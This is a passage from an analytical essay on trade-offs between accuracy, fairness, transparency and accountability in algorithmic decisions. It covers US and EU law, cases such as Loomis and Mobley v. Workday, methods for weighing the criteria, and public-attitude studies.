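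The Justice Department has gone further. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes a June 2026 opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel that would make such cases much harder to win. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. The person suing would need to find a less discriminatory alternative that is equally effective.

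The words "equally effective" can determine whether a slightly less accurate model counts as an alternative. Suppose one hiring model picks 80 good employees in every 100 hires and has an impact ratio of 0.70, while another picks 79 and has a ratio of 0.95. The second model fails the Justice Department's test because it picks one fewer good employee per 100 hires. The Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Wards Cove* (1989), and Congress responded in 1991 by telling courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that ruling. Lawyers disagree about what the earlier law required, so a court might accept the second model or reject it.

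An executive order or a Justice Department opinion can't repeal a statute. Job applicants can still sue employers under the 1991 law. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so the CFPB's change will probably matter most for credit cards, car loans and other unsecured or personal lending, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Intentional discrimination also remains illegal.

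States are also resisting. Fourteen attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That objection is strong against separate thresholds for each race, but weaker when a lender compares two models that don't use race and picks the one with the smaller disparity.

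### Transparency: reasons for refusing credit

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, a duty that long predates their use of machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or offer to supply them on request. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty has no exception for complex models, so a lender can't lawfully rely on a model, however accurate, without being able to identify the reasons for a refusal.

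The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The average may come from all applicants or from those who only just passed. The choice can change the answer:

| | Points for low debt | Points for job history |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 15 |
| Average, all applicants | 35 | 25 |
| Average, applicants who just passed | 25 | 28 |

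This person falls furthest behind on debt (15 points) when compared with all applicants, but on job history (13 points) when compared with those who just passed. The lender could lawfully give either as the main reason. The second comparison is probably more useful to someone planning to reapply, because it shows what separates them from people the lender accepted.

### Transparency: explanations in Europe

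The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Institutions may make them only in certain cases, such as with explicit consent, and must usually let people contest them and ask for a human to intervene. People can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A German woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the lender would not have one to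 give.

The Court went into more detail in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. That is close to the counterfactual explanations that Martens and colleagues discuss.

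Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. A country can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance. A regulator could use this procedure to discover that a model relied on gender, even if the company's explanation to the customer didn't mention it.

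The AI Act adds a right to explanation in cases where a person made the final decision. When a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision seriously affects someone, *Article 86* entitles that person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refusal that a caseworker signed after seeing a risk score could therefore fall under Article 86 but not under the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions.

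It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. The European Union postponed only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is in none of them, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, and the exemption for systems already on the market covers nearly the whole Act. A bank that refused to explain a decision today would have a serious defence on both grounds.

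### Loomis and the secret score

American criminal courts have accepted more secrecy. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge referred to a high COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's scientific validity because its developer kept the method secret.

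The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It let courts keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report containing a score to warn judges that the method was secret, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

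Checking the inputs helps a defendant whose record contains an error, but not one whose correct record receives too much weight. The warnings are also the same for every defendant, so a judge can't use them to tell which scores are wrong. In the apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the warnings that helped were about the particular case.

### Accountability: records, people and impact assessments

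From December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers will normally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers will have to keep technical documents for ten years. If a claimant appeals late, the log of their case could already be gone, even though the technical documents still exist.

Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let those people understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override it. Green's evidence suggests that many reviewers will struggle to do this, and the Act does not require deployers to measure whether reviewers succeed.

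Before first using many Annex III systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment covers who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring model doesn't have to do one.

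The Act also lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected violation. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the provision, under which the authority takes complaints into account when it monitors the market. The authority may fine the company or order changes, but the provision doesn't entitle the person who complained to a new decision.

### Can the vendor be liable?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

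US employment law mostly covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. In July 2024 the court decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that Workday was an agent, since its customers may have handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In May 2025 the court let the age claims proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of people (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

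Workday argued in January 2026 that the age-discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. In June the judge also allowed claims under California law, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

These rulings settle only whether the case can continue. If Mobley's theory succeeds, vendors would have a strong reason to test their models across all their customers, the level at which Bommasani and colleagues found people rejected from every job they applied for. The theory could also make vendors liable for thresholds that employers chose. A court could avoid this by asking which decisions each employer had delegated to the vendor.

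### Colorado between two laws

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI, but repealed it before it took effect. The law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops both duties, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

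Colorado's new AI law keeps requirements for transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. In December 2026, neither the 2024 law nor its replacement applies. Colorado has kept much of its approach to transparency and accountability but dropped the duty that dealt directly with fairness, leaving fairness to other discrimination laws.

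### Does the law set an exchange rate?

No law described here states how much accuracy a developer must give up for a given gain in fairness or transparency. The best-known US guidance, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in 2023, does not either. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including validity, fairness, explainability and accountability. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for the others, but does not otherwise rank the seven. It acknowledges that they can conflict and asks organisations to resolve the conflicts openly and justify the result.

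The law mostly sets minimum duties, some of which apply however accurate a model is. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A US lender must be able to give reasons for refusing credit. Within limits like these, a developer may choose the most accurate model available.

Other duties depend on words such as "appropriate", "sufficiently representative" and "necessary", which developers must first interpret for themselves. A court may later disagree with their judgement, as it could about the hiring model that picks one fewer good employee in every 100. The Justice Department's test comes closest to a fixed rate for trading effectiveness against disparity, because it would allow no loss of effectiveness in exchange for less disparity. If courts adopted it, an employer could defeat most proposed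 alternatives by showing that they were slightly less accurate, provided the test data were good enough to establish that the difference was real.

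## How should the criteria be weighed, and who should decide?

The law sets minimum duties and leaves institutions to choose among the models that meet them. Suppose a health service wants to offer follow-up appointments to patients who need them, and has tested four models on 1,000 patients:

| Model | Correct decisions per 1,000 | Recall disparity between two groups (the gap) | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
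| A | 910 | 20 points | Black box |
| B | 905 | 6 points | Black box |
| C | 900 | 5 points | Interpretable |
| D | 870 | 1 point | Interpretable |

Each step down the table loses some accuracy and narrows the gap, so all four models are on the Pareto frontier. The choice depends on the decision rule:

| Decision rule | Model chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | A |
| Highest accuracy with a gap of at most 10 points | B |
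| The same, but the model must also be interpretable | C |
| Weighted sum, if one point of gap is worth 1 correct decision | B |
| Weighted sum, if it is worth 6 | C |
| Weighted sum, if it is worth 10 | D |

A manager who already prefers one of these models can find a respectable rule that selects it.

### What each rule hides

Choosing by accuracy alone is quick, but Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) object in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* that picking one dominant criterion leaves no room for compromise and lets an institution avoid examining risks and benefits carefully. Here, choosing by accuracy gives the health service five more correct decisions per 1,000 than model B would, but makes the gap more than three times as wide.

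A minimum standard sets limits that every acceptable model must meet, such as at least 890 correct decisions and a gap of at most ten points. Anyone can check whether a model meets them, and a good result on one criterion can't make up for failing another. But B and C both pass, so the service still has to choose between them. A stricter standard of at least 903 correct decisions and a gap of at most five points would rule out all four models.

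Applying a constraint means choosing the most accurate model within the limits, but this doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to each limit. A limit of ten points leads to B, which loses five correct decisions and narrows the gap by 14 points. A limit of five leads to C, which loses five more and narrows the gap by one more point. A limit of four leads to D, which loses another 30 and narrows it by four more. The loss per point rises from about a third of a correct decision to five and then to 7.5, and a committee that chooses a five-point limit because five is a round number may never notice the increase.

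The test may also be too imprecise for the limit. If 100 patients in each group needed an appointment, chance alone would typically move the measured gap by about six points. A single patient would account for the difference between B's gap and C's.

A weighted sum states the price openly:

score = correct decisions − w × gap,

where *w* is the number of correct decisions that one point of gap is worth. If *w* is 6, model B scores 905 − 36 = 869 and C scores 900 − 30 = 870, so C wins narrowly. A wins if *w* is below about 0.36, B from there to 5, C from 5 to 7.5, and D above that. People who disagree about the exact value may still agree on the range. Interpretability counts for nothing in this formula unless someone gives it a number too. With *w* at 1, the service would choose C over B only if it thought that being able to read the model was worth more than four correct decisions per 1,000.

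Equal weights are not neutral, because the ranking they produce depends on how each criterion is scaled. Sanderson and colleagues describe a ranking method that first converts each criterion to a common scale. A common way to do this is to give the best model on each criterion 1 and the worst 0. With equal weights, B then scores 0.81 and C scores 0.77. If the service removes A from the list, C wins with 0.53 against 0.50 for B, even though neither model has changed and nobody was going to choose A. Removing A only narrowed the range of the gap, so each point of the gap had a larger effect on the score.

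*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that any trade-off between accuracy and fairness must take the form of a weighted sum. Roughly, if someone's preferences are consistent under uncertainty, and they always prefer a model that is better on every criterion, their overall preference behaves like a weighted sum. The sum adds utilities instead of raw measurements, so the twentieth point of a fairness gap can count for more than the first. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and the paper's worked example, COMPAS, shows that the verdict on a model depends on them. The theorem's consistency assumption also rules out absolute limits. Someone who thinks no gain in accuracy could justify a secret sentencing score would reject that assumption, and a minimum standard would suit them better.

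Expected-cost analysis starts from the harm that mistakes do. Suppose 100 patients in each group need an appointment, and missing one of them is five times as bad as offering an appointment to someone who doesn't need it:

| Model | Missed in group 1 | Missed in group 2 | Unneeded appointments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 | 330 |
| B | 22 | 28 | 45 | 295 |
| C | 18 | 23 | 59 | 264 |
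| D | 25 | 26 | 79 | 334 |

Model C has the lowest weighted error total, although it makes ten more mistakes than Model A. Model A has the lowest total only if a missed patient counts for less than about one and a half unneeded appointments.

The breakdown also shows that D, which has the smallest gap, misses more patients than C in both groups and offers more unneeded appointments. A weighted sum that counts a one-point reduction in the gap as equal to ten correct decisions would still lead to choosing D, which is levelling down.

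The total harm would be the same even if every missed patient came from one group. To calculate it, the analyst also has to put a number on harms such as humiliation or lost trust. Sanderson and colleagues warn that people who rate risks by likelihood and loss may overlook some harms and misjudge others.

Medical ethics offers a way to argue about a trade-off without a formula. Sanderson and colleagues adapt six conditions that a decision to override one principle in favour of another should meet:

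- The reasons for the favoured principle are stronger.
- Overriding the other principle has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
- No morally better alternative exists.
- The decision infringes the other principle as little as possible.
- The decision-maker keeps the harmful effects to a minimum.
- The decision-maker treats everyone affected impartially.

Model A would probably fail the third condition, since B is almost as accurate and has a much smaller gap. The conditions don't determine whether B or C is the better choice. They also leave the main judgement to whoever applies them. A developer who wants the greatest total benefit and one who wants to help the worst-off group could pick different models and both claim to meet the conditions. Sanderson and colleagues add that medicine has shared goals, a long professional history and established ways of holding practitioners responsible,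 most of which AI development lacks.

The health service could combine several of these methods. It could require recall of at least 70% in each group, which rules out A, and then choose the model with the lowest expected cost, which is C. It could also report how much the assumed costs would have to change to alter that choice.

### Why accountability is not another column

The first table has no column for accountability because the health service would normally be equally accountable whichever model it chose, so the column would add the same score to every row and leave the ranking unchanged.

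If accountability were scored, the service could also abolish appeals in return for a few more correct decisions. That would be hard to defend, because patients who still received wrong decisions would have no remedy. The other scores depend on accountability too. If no outsider can check the measured gap, or ask why the service valued a point at one correct decision instead of six, the service can pick whatever weights produce the model it wants. Someone therefore has to be answerable for the comparison before it begins.

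A service can still fail this precondition because of the particular model it uses. If staff can't give a patient a reason specific enough to dispute, and nobody checks the case independently, the service should drop the model however well it scores. Accountability above the minimum involves trade-offs, since a health service that hires more reviewers has less money for appointments.

### Does a trade-off between two numbers mean that two values conflict?

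The philosopher Sina Fazelpour argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that a frontier, which describes a set of models, need not mean that society must give up some of one value to get more of another. People often read it that way, but Fazelpour thinks they skip three questions when they do.

One question is whether the metrics measure what matters. When a target misrepresents one group more than another, as medical cost did in the Obermeyer study, a better target can improve both fairness and the kind of accuracy the institution cares about. Measures of interpretability can also miss what matters. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions after seeing that they came from a simple decision tree, although its simplicity was supposed to increase their trust.

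Another consideration is what people do with the predictions. Suppose doctors catch only ten of model A's 90 mistakes, because they tend to make the same ones, but catch 40 of C's 100. If they introduce no new errors, doctors using A make 920 correct decisions and doctors using C make 940, even though C is the less accurate model. Similarly, research on human teams suggests that the best group may not include the best individuals. But the experiments on explanations found that people who can see a model's reasons are seldom better at rejecting its mistakes, so the health service would have to test whether its doctors do better with C.

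Finally, the effects of a change over time matter. An update can make a model more accurate overall but less accurate in cases where staff had learned to rely on it, and decisions may get worse. Fazelpour also cites research on workplace diversity. Moving towards equal representation can lower the performance of a very homogeneous team but raise that of a team that is already somewhat diverse. An employer that looked only at the first stage would see the drop in performance and miss the later gain.

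One of Fazelpour's own examples, about lending, shows the limits of this argument. Suppose a lender equalises approval rates by lending to 100 more people from a disadvantaged group. The lender has no better information about them, and 75 repay while 25 default. Default is a sound target for prediction because both the lender and the borrowers care about it. The lender follows the scores automatically, so no human reviewer changes the result. Considering long-term effects makes the choice harder, because a default damages the borrower's credit record and may widen the difference between the groups. The extra lending leaves the group worse off overall if a default harms a borrower more than three times as much as a repaid loan helps one. If the harm is smaller, the group gains overall, but the 25 people who default are still worse off.

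Fazelpour accepts that the verdict in such a case depends on values. The argument shows that a frontier doesn't prove that the values conflict, but it doesn't show that they are compatible. It is most useful as a check before anyone weighs the criteria. If the target is sound and the institution knows how staff use the model and what happens afterwards, any remaining trade-off is probably real. For example, a donated kidney can go to only one patient, whatever model the hospital uses.

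The wider view also shows conflicts that the frontier leaves out. Consulting more people can improve a decision but also delay it. Defining the target precisely can also cause conflict, because people who disagree about what makes a "good applicant" can sometimes work together only while the definition stays vague.

### Accuracy or an explanation?

If the final choice depends on values, an institution could ask the public about theirs. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. Participants thought it most important to understand an AI that reviewed parole, and least important to understand one that organised photographs. On average, they rated explanations as more than moderately important whether the AI was 60% or 90% accurate.

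Participants cared less about explanations when having them meant giving up accuracy. Two of the studies used a slider with a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI at one end and the opposite at the other. The average answer favored accuracy, and did so more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. Other participants had rated explanations most important under those same conditions. The effect of stakes was extremely small in the larger of the two studies, which had 1,344 participants and showed each of them only one level of stakes.

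Nussberger and colleagues find this preference worrying. They use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people rely on without understanding. A doctor can prescribe a drug that works for unknown reasons, but may not foresee how it will interact with another drug. Opaque systems could also interact in unforeseen ways, for example when one diagnoses patients and another decides who gets treatment.

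People who have longer to think give more varied answers. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing four scenarios. In each scenario they voted for one of three systems:

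| | Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons for these votes suggest that they cared about what a person could do with an explanation. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to improve, and an offender could use one in rehabilitation. Jurors also expected the records used in hiring and criminal justice to be more biased than medical ones, and wanted people to be able to find the bias. In hiring they cared less about accuracy because they doubted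 that there was always one best person for a job. High stakes alone can't explain the votes, because the criminal-justice decision was also serious, and there the largest group chose the least accurate system.

Professionals may weigh these criteria differently from the people they serve. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey of 170 doctors in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the doctors weren't asked whether they would accept lower accuracy in exchange. Doctors also have to answer for their decisions, and patients may not share that reason for wanting explanations.

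### Accuracy or equality?

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked which measure of fairness best matches ordinary judgement. They recruited 100 people online for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. Each person compared up to 20 pairs of equally accurate algorithms, looking at each algorithm's predictions for ten imaginary people and the true outcomes, and picked the one they thought more discriminatory. Demographic parity best matched the answers of 80% of people in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario.

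This is surprising because demographic parity ignores the true outcomes. One possible reason is that people can see at a glance which group gets more positive predictions, but have to work out the error rates. To test this, the researchers gave 20 people in each scenario a version that displayed the disparities. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only nine in the cancer scenario.

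People may also like equal rates more than the methods needed to produce them. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants trusted a "fair" algorithm more than the control, but trusted an "affirmative" one, which gives priority to a historically disadvantaged group, less. Yet when base rates differ, a developer often can't equalise selection rates without favouring one group in some way.

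Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose among three algorithms with different levels of accuracy:

| | Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Middle | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

People gave accuracy more weight for skin cancer than for flu, and for deciding jail time than for setting bail. But the equal algorithm is less accurate for both women and men than either alternative, so someone who rejects it may object only to levelling down. The choice between the first two algorithms better tests how much people value equality, because the second raises accuracy for women by one percentage point and reduces it for men by seven.

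The most recent of these studies is by Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. They surveyed 777 people in the US, assigning each one to a single setting. The participants first rated decisions by people and by automated systems, and some then chose between fairness and accuracy:

| | Found human decisions acceptable | Found automated decisions acceptable | Put accuracy before fairness |
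|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentencing | 45.7% | 32.9% | 80% |
| Mortgages | 72.5% | 46.2% | 75% |
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% | 68% |
| Health insurance | 49% | 48% | 78% |

Participants significantly preferred human decisions in every setting except insurance. Many said that a person can consider circumstances missing from the data, such as an immigrant's short credit history. They also worried about human moods and prejudices, and some praised automated systems for treating everyone alike.

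Bosri and colleagues conclude that people's priorities depend on the setting. The differences between settings were clear when people weighed fairness against privacy, but not statistically significant when they weighed fairness against accuracy. In hiring, 76% put fairness ahead of the risk that an employee could work out whose sensitive data had trained the model, compared with 40% in mortgages. But the sensitive information was a criminal record in hiring and membership of a minority group in mortgages, and some participants thought employers ought to know about criminal records anyway. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the information.

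### How the questions shape the answers

Bosri and colleagues described a biased algorithm as one that "favors brunettes". They chose hair colour to avoid stirring up views about real groups, and "favors" to make it easier for participants to admit to accepting bias. The wording may have made bias seem almost harmless. Some participants reasoned that favouring a group was better than marginalising one, or that everyone else would at least get the correct result. But the researchers point out that when places are limited, a hiring model that favours one group shuts out others.

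The study's options also exaggerated the loss of accuracy that fairness requires. To remove the bias completely, participants had to accept a "highly incorrect" result, and they could not choose a neutral answer. Measured losses of accuracy are often much smaller. In the four-model example, moving from A to B narrows the gap by 14 points and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. Someone who rejects a highly incorrect system might well accept that smaller loss.

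Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They told participants that a more accurate AI makes fewer "mistakes", a word that may have made accuracy more attractive. Their slider didn't attach numbers to any position between the extremes, so a health service couldn't use the answers to set a weight for its own models.

The juries avoided some of these problems by giving people time and information, but the witnesses may have influenced the result. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal-justice experts, who would use the system rather than be subject to it. Hearing from a rejected job applicant might have moved the votes further towards explanation. The organisers also chose accuracy levels that made the choices clear, and real systems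 may perform differently.

All four studies asked about hypothetical decisions. Srivastava and colleagues note that their participants had nothing at stake and might have answered differently if an algorithm were going to judge them. Their sample also overrepresented self-described liberals, who made up 74% of participants but 33% of the US population.

Better surveys would still leave open whether public opinion is the right standard for fairness. Srivastava and colleagues hold that the right measure of fairness for a setting is the one that reflects people's own idea of it. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this treats people as good judges of what is fair and uses their answers as a "ground truth" for testing mathematical definitions. A majority can be wrong about fairness, particularly when the harm falls on a minority. Surveys and juries are more useful for the reasons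 they uncover than for their tallies. The jurors' point about what a person can do with an explanation is a good argument regardless of how many of them made it.

### Who should decide?

Developers already make many of these choices. They know which models are possible and what each would sacrifice, and only they can produce the table the health service needs. But Sanderson and colleagues report that many developers are unaware of the trade-offs. If their employer has no policy, the result can depend on the team's knowledge and preferences. The developer's company may also profit more from accuracy than from fairness. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, add that technical staff often struggle to recognise ethical issues and may miss problems that arise only once people use the system.

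Fazelpour argues that other people can't settle the values and leave developers to carry them out, because decisions that look technical, such as the choice of target variable, are already decisions about values. Whoever weighs the criteria therefore needs to understand how the developers built the models.

The institution that uses the model knows its budget, its staff and the people it serves, and it has to answer for the decisions. But it can also have a strong interest in the result. A bank, for example, loses money on each default but doesn't bear the harm to a creditworthy applicant it refuses. The institution may also depend on a vendor for facts about the model. Amsterdam's handling of Smart Check shows that a public body can explain its choice of measure and stop when the results disappoint, but also that it can easily press on over the objections of the people affected.

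Legislators and regulators can impose the same minimum on every institution, including those that would prefer none, and elected legislators have the authority to settle public disagreements about values. But they are furthest from the individual case. Van der Veer and colleagues use the juries' votes to argue against a universal right to an explanation and in favour of separate rules for each field. The UK's data-protection regulator, which helped fund the juries, drew on the findings for its guidance. Separate rules would fit public opinion better, but they could fail a stroke patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis. A hospital could use the most accurate system for everyone and have a doctor discuss the result with patients who ask.

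The people affected have the strongest claim to be heard, because the mistakes harm them. They may also know things the institution doesn't, such as how often flatmates pay rent through one account. Yurrita and colleagues want assessments to include several groups with different standpoints, and to give each group information in a form it can use. Their framework arranges values in a circle, with related values side by side and those likely to conflict further apart, so a discussion can start from the conflicts.

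However, the people affected don't all want the same thing. In the health service's case, they include the patients model A would find and those it would miss. A vote could let the larger group shift the harm onto the smaller one. In the prison setting of the Bosri study, people who said they belonged to a minority group found automated decisions less acceptable than other people did, although the difference was only just significant and did not appear in the other three settings. Some participants in the study also believed automated systems handle large amounts of data without error, so consultation has to include honest information about how the systems fail.

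Legislators, developers, the people affected and the institution using the model should share the decision. Legislators are best placed to set minimum standards that no institution may trade away. Developers can present a range of models, with the uncertainty in each measurement, instead of one finished product. The people affected should have a chance to question what the model predicts, which groups are compared and how harmful each type of mistake is considered, before anyone knows which model those choices favour. The institution then chooses a model, publishes its reasons and remains accountable for them.

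For the four models, the health service could give those reasons in a paragraph. It might say that it required a recall of at least 70% in each group and treated a missed patient as being as bad as five unneeded appointments, so it chose C. C makes five fewer correct decisions per 1,000 than B, but it misses fewer patients and lets doctors see how it reaches a prediction. If a patients' group disputed the figure of five, the service could show that C would still have the lowest weighted total of errors if the figure were two. If the developer later updated the model, the service would have to run the comparison again, because its reasons might no longer hold.
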